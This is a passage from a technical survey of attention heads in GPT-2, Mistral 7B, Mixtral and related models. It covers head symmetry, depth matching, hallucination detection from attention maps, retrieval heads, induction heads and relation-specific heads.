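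Mistral's heads can be reordered in fewer ways because its query heads share keys and values. Swapping only query heads 0 and 4, for example, would pair each with the wrong KV head. The four query heads within a group can be reordered without changing the layer's output, and so can whole groups if each keeps its KV head. This gives 8! × (4!)⁸, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁵, possible orders per layer, compared with 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, if every head had separate keys and values. Even 4.4 × 10¹⁵ is far too many for a head's index to mean anything in another model.

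Mixtral is the likely exception, because it probably inherited Mistral's heads in their original order.

### Two models with the same 32 by 32 grid

Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, has 32 layers of 32 heads, just like Mistral 7B. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used this to test whether heads at the same position behave alike. For each head and each word of a model's answer, they calculated the lookback ratio

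ρ = p / (p + r)

where p is the head's average attention to a token of the prompt and r is its average attention to a token of the answer so far. A ratio near 1 means that the head attends mainly to the prompt. Low ratios can be a sign that the model is making something up.

Llama and Mistral both described a restaurant from a data record, and both wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday, although it was closed on Mondays. At the word "Sunday", head 13 in layer 30 had a ratio close to the maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral. Across all 1,024 head positions, the correlation between the two models was 0.04. Bar-Shalom and colleagues repeated the test on 104 made-up words that appeared in both models' answers. The correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

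Some of this mismatch could come from the texts, because each model was processing its own answer and "Sunday" came at a different point in each. Comparing Mistral's attention patterns on two different answers would show how much this matters.

If both models had high ratios in the same layers, the correlation would be clearly positive even with the heads shuffled within each layer. The correlation is low, so either the ratio varies mainly between heads in the same layer, or the two models attend to the prompt in different layers. Correlating the 32 layer averages would help to distinguish these explanations.

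### A monitor that ignores head numbers

Bar-Shalom and colleagues then built LEMON, a network that reads a model's attention maps and flags text that is likely to be made up. LEMON also uses the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. It treats every head the same way and averages over all heads and layers at the end, so shuffling the heads within a layer can't change its output.

They trained LEMON on five of six models and tested it on the sixth, rotating which model was left out. The score is the percentage of cases in which a monitor rates a random made-up stretch of text as more suspicious than a random accurate one, so guessing scores 50%.

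| Monitor | Average over six unseen models | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, paired by head number | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| Lookback ratios, after matching heads | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| LEMON, rebuilt so that head numbers matter | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| Token probabilities, without training | 59.8 | 67.6 |
| Token probabilities, with a trained network | 64.5 | 67.1 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 65.6 | 66.6 |
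| LEMON | 69.4 | 68.5 |

Monitors that rely on head numbers do badly on a new model, as expected from the symmetry argument. LEMON does much better. In further tests on ten models it had never seen, it scored 67.7, compared with 53.8 for raw token probabilities. Even when Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on a single model, it averaged 66.9 on the other five.

Attention contributes less than the gap between LEMON and the simplest monitors suggests. A trained network that uses only token probabilities averages 64.5, so attention maps add about 5 points on average, but only 1.4 on Mistral.

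Explicitly matching the heads improved the lookback monitor from 51.5 to 57.1, still below untrained token probabilities. But the matching was weak, because it described each head only by its average lookback ratio over a single answer, and two heads with the same average can do very different things. The matched ratios also went into a much simpler classifier than LEMON, so the comparison doesn't show that matching heads is a bad idea in general.

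LEMON averages over all heads and layers, so any pattern it detects must be visible without knowing a head's position. This supports the view that some attention structure generalises by kind or proportion, though not by position. The evidence doesn't cover GPT-2 or Mixtral, since neither is among the 16 models in the study.

### Matching layers by relative depth

It is better to compare a layer of GPT-2 small with a band of Mistral layers than with a single one, because GPT-2 small has 12 layers and Mistral has 32, so each GPT-2 layer covers as much relative depth as 2.7 Mistral layers. GPT-2 small's sixth layer, for example, covers the stretch from 42% to 50% of the model's depth, which corresponds to roughly layers 13 to 15 of Mistral, counted from zero. The usual formula picks a single layer by multiplying the GPT-2 layer number by 32/12 and rounding down, but the result depends on how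 the layers are numbered. For the sixth layer, it gives Mistral's fourteenth layer if numbering starts at zero and its sixteenth if numbering starts at one.

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) tested whether layers at the same relative depth correspond across models. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models, including Mistral 7B, and recorded the residual stream at each text's last token after every layer. For each text and layer, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar vectors. Two layers count as similar if their lists overlap, so this method can compare models with different widths and tokenizers.

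In one example, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B shared seven of their ten texts. Two random lists would share 0.05 texts on average. Layers 10 and 30 of the same Llama model shared none. For every pair of models, layers at roughly corresponding depths were more similar than other pairs of layers, and a statistical test that allowed for the resemblance between neighbouring layers confirmed this.

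The correspondence is only approximate, though. In that example, layer 10 is 31% of the way through Llama's 32 layers, while layer 20 is 48% of the way through Gemma's 42. The mismatch is greater between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Their early layers match almost one to one, while many middle layers of Llama correspond to a few in Mistral. By relative depth, Mistral's tenth layer should match Llama's twenty-fifth, but a one-to-one match would place it near Llama's tenth.

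Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs a certain number of layers to parse its input, but that the more abstract work in the middle can fit into fewer. They find that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match one to one across models. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so it would have to compress this early stage too. It isn't among their 24 models, but comparing each of its layers with each of Mistral's would take only 384 comparisons. Layers could then be paired by measured similarity instead of relative depth.

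All of this evidence concerns the residual stream, so heads have to be tested separately. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) plotted heads from models with 2 to 12 layers according to how their outputs varied between texts. Heads at similar relative depths clustered together, even across models with different numbers of layers. This is encouraging, but the clusters were judged by eye from a flattened plot, and the models were all small and similar in design.

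### Which depths matter in Mistral?

Matching heads by relative depth may be misleading if the matched layers differ greatly in importance. Researchers have studied importance by removing layers. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) ranks attention layers by how similar their output is to their input, on the assumption that layers which change their input little are expendable. In Mistral, the early layers change their input the most, and the later ones are usually removed first.

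The paper also cites earlier results on how many attention layers Mistral can lose. Removing eight of the 32, which hold a quarter of all heads, lowered average accuracy on several tests only from 0.703 to 0.697, whereas removing eight feed-forward layers lowered it to 0.534. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 0.25, Mistral stayed above 0.6 without 12 of its attention layers but fell below 0.3 without four of its feed-forward layers.

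Llama-2-7B behaved similarly in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024), where skipping a third of the attention layers lowered the average score on four tests from 54.3 to 52.5. The MMLU score fell more, from 46.6 to 39.4, but this was partly offset in the average by a rise from 38.8 to 42.2 on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions.

Whole layers can also be removed. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) removed the deepest layers of several models, then briefly retrained the rest. Llama-2-70B's accuracy at answering questions stayed about the same until 40% to 50% of its layers had been removed, then dropped sharply.

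Mistral's late heads may still be useful despite these results. The residual stream vector usually gets longer as layers add to it, so an addition of the same size changes it less in a late layer. Ranking layers by similarity therefore tends to select late layers for removal for that reason alone. Multiple-choice exams also test only some of what heads do. Two of the eight strongest retrieval heads that Tran and colleagues list for Mistral are in layers 28 and 30, and short exam questions contain little for them to retrieve.

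The results suggest that comparing percentages of head types can be misleading. If a large share of Mistral's late heads make little difference to its predictions, including them lowers the percentage of every other type. A researcher could report two percentages for each type, one based on all heads and one based only on heads whose removal measurably harms prediction.

### Using GPT-2 XL to separate depth from family

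GPT-2 XL, with its 48 layers, can help to separate the effect of depth from the other differences between GPT-2 small and Mistral. Suppose that some type of head first appears halfway through GPT-2 small. The other two models could then show several combinations:

| First appears in GPT-2 small | In GPT-2 XL | In Mistral 7B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of depth | 50% | 50% | relative depth is the right scale |
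| 50% | 12.5% | 19% | the type needs a fixed number of layers, here six |
| 50% | 50% | 19% | the two families differ |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | larger or deeper models develop it relatively earlier |

The same reasoning applies to attention sinks, which Gu and colleagues found in 77% of heads in GPT-2 XL and 97% in Mistral. GPT-2 XL has more layers than Mistral, so depth could explain the gap only if deeper models had fewer sinks.

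GPT-2 XL is also wider than GPT-2 small and has more heads per layer, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of depth from that of size. It would help to use all four GPT-2 models, which have 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers, since Mistral's 32 falls between the second and third. If a measurement changes steadily across the four and Mistral's value is far from that trend, depth alone doesn't explain the difference.

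Depth also affects how heads can work together. A head can use the output of any head in an earlier layer, as an induction head uses that of a previous-token head. With L layers of H heads, the number of such ordered pairs is

H² × L(L − 1) / 2

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 1,200 | 1,024 |
| Pairs of layers | 66 | 1,128 | 496 |
| Pairs of heads that could work together | 9,504 | 705,000 | 507,904 |

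Mistral has about 7 times as many heads as GPT-2 small but 53 times as many pairs of heads in different layers. A search for cooperating heads therefore needs a stricter cut-off in Mistral. A test that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs would give up to about 95 false positives in GPT-2 small and 5,000 in Mistral. GPT-2 XL has even more pairs than Mistral, so a type of cooperation that appears in Mistral but not in GPT-2 XL probably doesn't depend on the number of possible pairs.

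### Matching heads by their patterns

Matching by pattern starts with a description of each head that doesn't mention its position. *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*, an online project with interactive tools, does this in five steps:

1. It runs varied texts through several models and saves the attention patterns.
2. It calculates a set of hand-designed features for each pattern. Examples of possible features are the share of attention on the previous token and the average distance.
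3. It puts the features on a common scale and uses principal component analysis to reduce them to the few combinations that vary most.
4. Each head now has a cloud of points, one per pattern, and the project measures the distances between clouds.
5. It uses these distances to place all the heads on a single map, where heads with similar patterns lie close together.

Using a cloud instead of an average keeps information about how a head varies across texts. A head that always gives half its attention to the previous token has a tight cloud. A head that gives the previous token all of its attention in half of the texts and none in the others has the same average, but its cloud forms two clumps.

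Hand-designed features can capture only what their designers thought of. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, instead let a network learn the features. They trained their model, AP-MAE, on 72 million attention maps of 256 by 256 tokens. It treats each map as a picture, hides half of it and learns to fill in the gaps. To do this well, it has to learn the common shapes, and its internal description of a map can then be used to group heads.

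Attention sinks dominated the attention maps, so AP-MAE learned little until it was trained on the logarithm of each weight. In a row with weights of 0.85, 0.09 and 0.03, the gap between the last two is 8% of the gap between the first two. On a logarithmic scale it is 49%, so the fainter structure counts for much more.

To test whether the learned features carry over between models, Katzy and colleagues trained one AP-MAE on each of three StarCoder2 models, which write code, and tested each on all three. The error was 0.0071 to 0.0076 when the training and test model were the same. It was 0.0076 to 0.0078 when AP-MAE moved between the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but 0.0093 to 0.0101 when it moved to or from the one with 15 billion. They call the loss minor, though at worst the error rose by about 40%, and the test covered only one model family processing Java code. AP-MAE may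 transfer less well from GPT-2 to Mistral, where the tokenizer and position encoding also change.

Once each head has a description, a researcher still has to decide how to pair them. Here are three invented heads from each model, described by how much attention they give to the previous token and their score on an induction test:

| Head | Previous token | Induction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 head G1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
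| GPT-2 head G2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 head G3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Mistral head M1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Mistral head M2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Mistral head M3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The distance between any two heads is the sum of their differences on the two features. For G1 and M1, it is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G1** | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| **G2** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| **G3** | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

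In a one-to-one assignment, each head has exactly one partner. Matching the closest pair first, G2 and M1, leaves G1 with M2 and G3 with M3, for a total distance of 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.1. The best of the six possible assignments pairs G1 with M1, G2 with M2 and G3 with M3, for a total of 0.9. With 32 heads, there are too many assignments to try, but the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best one quickly. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used it to match heads within layers at the same relative depth.

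A many-to-one assignment matches each GPT-2 head to its closest Mistral head, even if another GPT-2 head already has that match. G1 and G2 then both match M1, G3 matches M3, and the total falls to 0.6. M2 has no partner, which may be more accurate, since the one-to-one method paired it with G2 only because M1 was taken.

For GPT-2 small and Mistral, many-to-one matching is usually the better choice, because a one-to-one assignment would leave at least 880 of Mistral's 1,024 heads without a partner, however similar the models were. Finding the closest Mistral head for each GPT-2 head shows whether GPT-2's patterns recur in Mistral. Matching in the other direction shows whether Mistral has patterns that GPT-2 lacks.

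Matching in either direction requires a correction for the number of candidates, because the best match among 1,024 heads will be closer than the best among 144 even if all the resemblances are accidental. One remedy is to draw 144 Mistral heads at random, find the best matches among them, and repeat this many times. Comparing only heads at similar relative depths also reduces accidental matches, but the matches then can't be used as evidence that similar heads sit at similar depths.

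### How well do two copies of the same model match?

A match between GPT-2 and Mistral can look poor simply because training is partly random. The natural yardstick is to train the same design several times from different random seeds and compare the copies. Bali and colleagues did this for 26 combinations of architecture and training method. They trained 50 copies of each small design, with 2 to 8 layers, and five copies of each of two versions of GPT-2 small. For every head in one copy, they measured stability as follows:

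1. They ran the same 100 prompts through two copies and calculated the cosine similarity between the head's attention map and that of each head in the same layer of the other copy.
2. They averaged the similarities over the prompts and kept the highest average, which belongs to the best match.
3. They repeated this for all other copies and averaged the results.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth before recovering. In designs with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was always between 40% and 80% of the way through. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches across layers, the best match for most heads was still at the same depth, but heads in the middle often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

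Several other things affected stability:

- **Longer prompts lowered it.** Stability dropped sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, mostly in the middle layers. A yardstick from short prompts would therefore be too strict for long ones.
- **The training method mattered.** AdamW, a common optimiser that steadily shrinks a model's weights, made heads more stable in the deeper designs than its predecessor Adam, with almost no effect on how well the models predicted text.
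- **The residual stream varied less than the heads.** Different sets of heads can evidently produce similar results, which may be why Wolfram and Schein found such good agreement between whole layers.

Unstable heads also seemed to matter more in later layers, judging by how much worse the model predicted text without them. The correlations behind this were small and noisy.

Cosine similarity probably makes the copies look more alike than they are. Two heads with the rows (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though they attend to completely different tokens apart from the sink in the first column. Heads in the same layer also resembled each other more in early and late layers than in middle ones, so a good match in an early or late layer may only mean that many heads there were interchangeable. Removing the sink and comparing the best match with a typical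 head from the same layer would give a more useful score.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured attention to the previous token throughout training in nine copies of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. Strong previous-token heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in all of them, but their location varied. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others. That model has six layers, so a shift of one layer is equivalent, relative to depth, to more than five layers in Mistral. A difference of a few layers between GPT-2 and Mistral is therefore weak evidence that the families differ.

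These studies suggest judging any match between GPT-2 and Mistral against the match between retrained copies of GPT-2. Suppose that middle-layer heads in the two models match with a score of 0.65, and that the GPT-2 copies reach 0.70 on the same measure. Most of the mismatch would then be no more than we would expect from retraining. In the first layer, where copies can score close to 1.0, the same 0.65 would point to a real difference. The published scores can't be used directly as a baseline, because GPT-2 and Mistral split text into different tokens and their raw maps don't line up. But Bali and colleagues have released their models, so anyone can score the GPT-2 copies with features that work across tokenizers. Retraining Mistral 7B would be far more expensive, and no set of retrained copies appears to be public, so for now the baseline covers only GPT-2.

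## Do the same kinds of heads appear in each model?

Most head types that researchers first described in GPT-2 also appear in other model families. Many of the tests did not include Mistral or Mixtral, so some of the evidence comes from similar models such as Meta's Llama. Researchers have measured retrieval heads in Mistral and Mixtral, but not in GPT-2. These heads attend to the passage that a model is copying from a long text.

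### Retrieval heads in four families

Wu and colleagues looked for retrieval heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test. They inserted one sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. One needle recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park as the ideal way to enjoy sunny weather in San Francisco. A head copies a token if, as the model generates that token, the head gives its largest attention weight to the same token in the needle. Its score for one test is

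retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copied / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Only the largest weight in a row counts, so if a head puts 0.5 of its attention on a sink and 0.4 on the right token, that token adds nothing to its score.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and 10 positions for the needle. They averaged each head's scores and called it a retrieval head if the average was above 0.1. The models were from the Llama 2, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, plus Mistral-7B-v0.2, its instruction-tuned version and Mixtral. In every model, between 3% and 6% of heads were retrieval heads, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

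A share of 3% to 6% means 31 to 61 retrieval heads each in Mistral and Mixtral, and 101 to 202 in Yi-34B, which has 3,360 heads in total. The number of retrieval heads therefore seems to grow with model size, as it must if the proportion generalises. However, the range is wide enough that one model could have twice the share of another.

The share also depends heavily on the cut-off. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) ran the needle test in five languages and counted every head that scored at least 0.01. At that cut-off, 18% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 21% in Phi-3.5 and 26% in Qwen2.5-7B retrieve in at least one language. Pooling five languages inflates these figures, but the 84 Llama heads that retrieve in all five are still 8% of its total, a larger share than Wu and colleagues found in any model with the higher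 cut-off.

Wu and colleagues also correlated retrieval scores across models. The correlation was above 0.8 between a base model and its variants, counting Mixtral as a variant of Mistral, and below 0.1 between models from different families.

The high correlation is good evidence that Mixtral inherited Mistral's attention heads, because the scores of two separately trained models would not correlate this strongly. It also means that the retrieval heads in the two models are not independent findings.

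The low correlation is much less informative, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Suppose that 5% of heads retrieve in each of two 32-layer models, and that they are all in the same 10 layers but at random positions within each layer. If each head counts only as retrieving or not, the correlation between the models is only about 0.12. Wu and colleagues attribute the low values to different training recipes, but two copies of one model trained from different random seeds might correlate just as weakly.

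### What happens without retrieval heads?

When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of the heads in a model of Mistral's size, every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Masking random heads lowered scores much less.

More detailed tests of these effects used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads reduced the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% and 23.1% in two comparisons. On exam questions and maths problems, masking made little difference when the model answered immediately but did a lot of harm when it wrote out its reasoning first, probably because it then had to look back at the question and its own earlier steps.

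As more heads were removed, the model first lost parts of the needle, for example giving the sandwich but not Dolores Park, and later made up an answer. When a model was making something up, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. This fits the view that heads attend to sinks when they have found nothing relevant.

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) used this damage in *DeCoRe*, a method for reducing made-up answers. They ran a model with and without its retrieval heads and favoured the tokens that the intact model rated more highly. This raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 60.6% to 66.1% on a test that replaces the answer in a document with a different one and checks whether the model follows the document. They also applied the method to Mistral.

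Because of these experiments, the evidence for retrieval heads in Mistral is stronger than for most other head types. The experiments don't cover the first version of the model, which, according to Wu and colleagues, fails the needle test because of its sliding window.

### Different heads for different tasks and tokens

Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, did study the instruction-tuned first version, after widening its window to 16,000 tokens and training its attention layers on longer texts. They measured retrieval scores on several tasks and calculated the cosine similarity between the resulting lists of scores:

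| Scores compared | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One-step and multi-step questions | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Multi-step questions and citing a document by number | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Citing a document by number and attending to the evidence in it | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Mistral therefore has no single list of retrieval heads that holds for every task. Tasks that use similar heads to one another in one model also do so in the other, which is a modest sign of shared structure. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) adds that the original score counts only exact copying, so it can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it.

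The active heads also change from one token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an average of 13 of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads copied at each step, but 238 did so at least once. The sets for consecutive tokens had an average overlap of only 0.28, where 1 would mean identical sets.

Across the five models in that study, which did not include Mistral, the share of heads that ever copied ranged from 11% in Llama 2 13B to 36% in Qwen3-8B. On this measure, the share varies much more between models than the original study's range of 3% to 6% suggests.

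Lin and colleagues also masked whichever heads were copying at each step. This did more harm than masking the same number of heads from the top of a fixed ranking, so they called the active heads irreplaceable. But they chose the active heads after seeing which token the model was about to produce, an advantage the fixed ranking lacked.

### A short needle test for GPT-2

No published study seems to report retrieval scores for GPT-2. GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens, about the length of the shortest texts in the original test, but a researcher could build a version with texts of 200 to 900 tokens. OpenAI didn't train GPT-2 to answer questions, so the researcher would have to supply the correct answer one token at a time and record where each head attends just before each token. The test would then measure whether a head attends to the right place, even if GPT-2 wouldn't have produced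 the answer itself.

Induction heads would complicate the result. Suppose the needle contains "sandwich in Dolores Park" and the answer so far is "sandwich in Dolores". An induction head at "Dolores" then attends to "Park" in the needle, which is the same behaviour the retrieval score measures. The original test has this problem too, but it would be worse with a short text, which contains fewer false matches that an induction head could attend to instead.

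The first token of the answer is the most useful to score, because there are no earlier answer tokens for an induction head to match. This only works if the question doesn't end with the words that precede the answer in the needle, since an induction head could match those instead. Running the same short test on Mistral would show whether the two models have similar shares of retrieval heads.

### Induction heads

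On a sequence of T random tokens shown twice, a head's induction score is its average attention to the token after the earlier copy:

I = (1 / (T − 1)) Σ aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₜ₊₁, summed over i = T + 1 to 2T − 1

Here the subscript t stands for T. A head that always gives all its attention to the right token scores 1.

Researchers turn this score into a count in different ways. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses T = 50 and counts every head above 0.3 and none below 0.1. Between those values, whether a head counts depends on the shape of the ranked scores, so a head with a score of 0.2 can count as an induction head in one model and not in another.

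Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, applied the same test for induction heads to all four sizes of GPT-2, seven Pythia models and Llama-2-7B, which has as many heads as Mistral. The scores were similar across model sizes, and the strongest heads were generally in early to middle layers. This is the best evidence that induction heads appear both in GPT-2 and in a larger, more modern model. It can't show whether they make up the same share of heads in each model, because Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads in every model. That gives 3 heads in GPT-2 small and 20 in Llama-2-7B, regardless of how many induction heads each model has.

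Other studies allow a rough comparison of the share of heads that are induction heads. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), about 3% of heads in Llama 3 8B scored at least 0.3, and some reached 0.98. Earlier studies of GPT-2 small name at least five induction heads (5.1, 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9), or 3.5% of its heads. The percentages are close, but the GPT-2 studies didn't use that cut-off to compile the list, so the agreement could be accidental.

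The evidence on depth is of similar quality. GPT-2 small's five heads are 42% to 50% of the way through the model. Olsson and colleagues found that most induction heads form before the halfway point in models with 24 and 40 layers, but near the end in very small ones. However, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) lists heads in layers 9, 18 and 21 among the strongest token copiers in OLMo-2-7B, which has 32 layers, so induction heads can also be well past the middle. The paper distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts, and studies both in Llama-2-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

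Published induction scores for Mistral are hard to believe. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 0.54 over the heads of Mistral 7B v0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If we take those figures literally, nearly every head gives about half of its attention to the induction target, which would leave little room for sinks or previous-token heads.

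The reported mean score for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 79% of its heads would be above 0.3, compared with 3% in the closely related Llama 3 8B. The calculation behind the reported scores probably differs from the formula in the paper.

The removal experiments in the same paper are more useful. Bajaj and colleagues showed models 500 common words in random order, then repeated one of them and measured the probability that the model assigned to the word that had originally followed it. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, removing the top-ranked head left this probability at 4.3%, and removing the top 100 left it at 1.4%. Removing 100 random heads increased it. So Mistral seems to have heads that perform induction, though their number is unknown. The evidence is less clear for the base version, because it tended to repeat the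 current word instead of continuing the sequence.

Yin and Steinhardt also measured function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a few examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. These heads are usually slightly deeper than induction heads. Their scores were very low in Llama-2-7B, so Mistral may not have strong ones either.

### A census of Mistral's heads on ordinary prose

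Random tokens reveal what a head can do, but not what it usually does. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B attend in passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Sinks took 60% of all attention. Vig and Belinkov's figure for the first token in GPT-2 small was 57%, although Oskin also counts line breaks and the first 64 positions as sinks. The remaining attention was distributed as follows:

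| Target | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| Tokens 2 to 64 places back | 37.2% |
| Content words at least 65 places back | 18.4% |
| Function words at least 65 places back | 17.3% |
| Induction targets | 3.4% |
| An earlier copy of the current token, or the token before that copy | 2.5% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, and matching quotes or brackets | 5.8% |

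The previous token was the main target for 214 of the 1,024 heads (21%). These aren't necessarily all previous-token heads in the sense used for GPT-2, because a head's main target can receive little of its attention. The median head put only 23% of its non-sink attention on its main target, and Oskin classes 1,005 of the heads as diffuse.

Kissane and colleagues concluded that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads do several unrelated jobs. They examined what heads output and Oskin examined where heads attend, so the percentages aren't comparable. But both methods suggest that most heads in GPT-2 and Mistral do more than one job.

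Oskin also tested how heads respond to longer matches. In Mistral, 107 heads responded clearly when a single token matched an earlier part of the text, and 101 of them responded more strongly when more tokens matched. Five responded about equally to short and long matches. GPT-2 small has at least one head of each type, since head 5.1 needs a match of two or more tokens while 5.5 responds strongly to one. Scoring all of GPT-2's heads the same way would show whether most of them are also sensitive to match length.

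A small group of Mistral heads was especially good at predicting the next word from earlier text. Oskin picked the 16 best heads on each half of the novels, and 13 were on both lists. All 13 are in layers 15 to 22, between 47% and 69% of the way through the model.

Oskin equates these 13 heads with Wu and colleagues' retrieval heads, but the definitions differ by one position. The 13 heads attend to an earlier copy of the current token, as duplicate-token heads do, whereas the retrieval score measures attention to the token after that copy. Calculating both scores for the same heads would show whether the two groups are the same.

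### Relations in the weights

Elhelo and Geva did not have to choose texts, because MAPS infers a head's function from its weights. They used it to test every head in six models for 20 relations, such as country to capital, adjective to comparative, word to first letter and English to French. The highest score for each relation was similar across models, despite large differences in architecture and training data. They take this as support for the idea that different networks learn similar features.

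The results also hold when the models run. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads for the country-to-capital relation cut accuracy at naming capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%. In each model, 20% to 36% of the heads that MAPS classified lower the score of a related token for at least one relation. Suppression, which researchers had studied closely in GPT-2's head 10.7, is therefore common in other model families too.

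The models differ in how specialised their heads are. Elhelo and Geva sorted the 20 relations into four categories (algorithms, knowledge, language and translation) and counted the heads that serve more than one:

| Model | Heads in all | Keys and values | Classified heads that serve several categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | separate | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 1,024 | separate | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | separate | 20% |
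| Pythia 12B | 1,440 | separate | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | shared | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | shared | 11% |

The share generally falls as models get larger, but Llama 3.1 8B is well below Pythia 12B. Elhelo and Geva suggest that grouped-query attention may be the reason. The number of heads can't explain the trend, because Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all have 1,024. Training data is another possible explanation, because the two Llama models share that too.

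Mistral and Mixtral are not among the six models. Given Mistral's size and shared keys, its figure might be near Llama's 11%, but that is a guess based on one model family.

Testing Mistral would take little compute, and the main change would be to the cut-off. Elhelo and Geva usually checked whether the right token was among the top 10 in vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens and the top 25 in Llama's vocabulary of 130,000, which is about 0.02% in both cases. The equivalent for Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000 would be the top 6.

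### Other roles in Llama, Qwen and Yi

*Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to predict from the heads' outputs which of eight mental functions a question requires, such as retrieval, recall, calculation or inference. In all six Llama, Qwen and Yi models, the heads that contributed most to each function were few. In Llama 3.1 8B, they ranged from 3.4% of heads for inference to 6.5% for retrieval.

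These percentages are a poor basis for comparing models, because even the ranking of functions depends on the cut-off. With a fixed cut-off, inference has the fewest heads of the eight functions. When Ma and colleagues set the cut-off where each function's ranked curve levels off, inference had 139 heads and calculation had 59.

Removing heads gave firmer results. The table shows the share of answers that stayed about the same:

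| Heads removed | Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7% | 83.8% | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2% | 33.3% | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Recall heads | 75.3% | 38.4% | 71.2% | 30.3% |

Qwen and Llama both have heads that matter for retrieval, but they separate retrieval from recall to different degrees. In Qwen, retrieval heads matter mainly for retrieval and recall heads mainly for recall. In Llama, removing retrieval heads changes slightly more recall answers than removing recall heads does.

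Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, identified important heads without a classifier. They switched off many random combinations of heads in Llama and Qwen models and used the changes in accuracy to work out which heads mattered. Removing just five heads lowered performance at a skill such as mathematics by up to 60%, with little effect on unrelated tasks. Some other heads were essential for many tasks. The models also performed poorly when the specialised heads were kept but most of the others were removed, so the specialised heads are necessary for a skill but don't produce it alone.

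The reported depth of retrieval heads also differs between families. Ma and colleagues found them mainly in the middle layers. Patel and colleagues, using the needle test, found 18 of Qwen2.5-7B's 50 strongest retrieval heads in the last three of its 28 layers. Because the two studies used different methods as well as different models, this is weak evidence against a common depth, but there is no good evidence for one either.

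The main results of these newer studies all concern dense models. Among the models described here, Mixtral is the only mixture-of-experts model in which researchers have measured retrieval heads.

### The name circuit outside GPT-2 small

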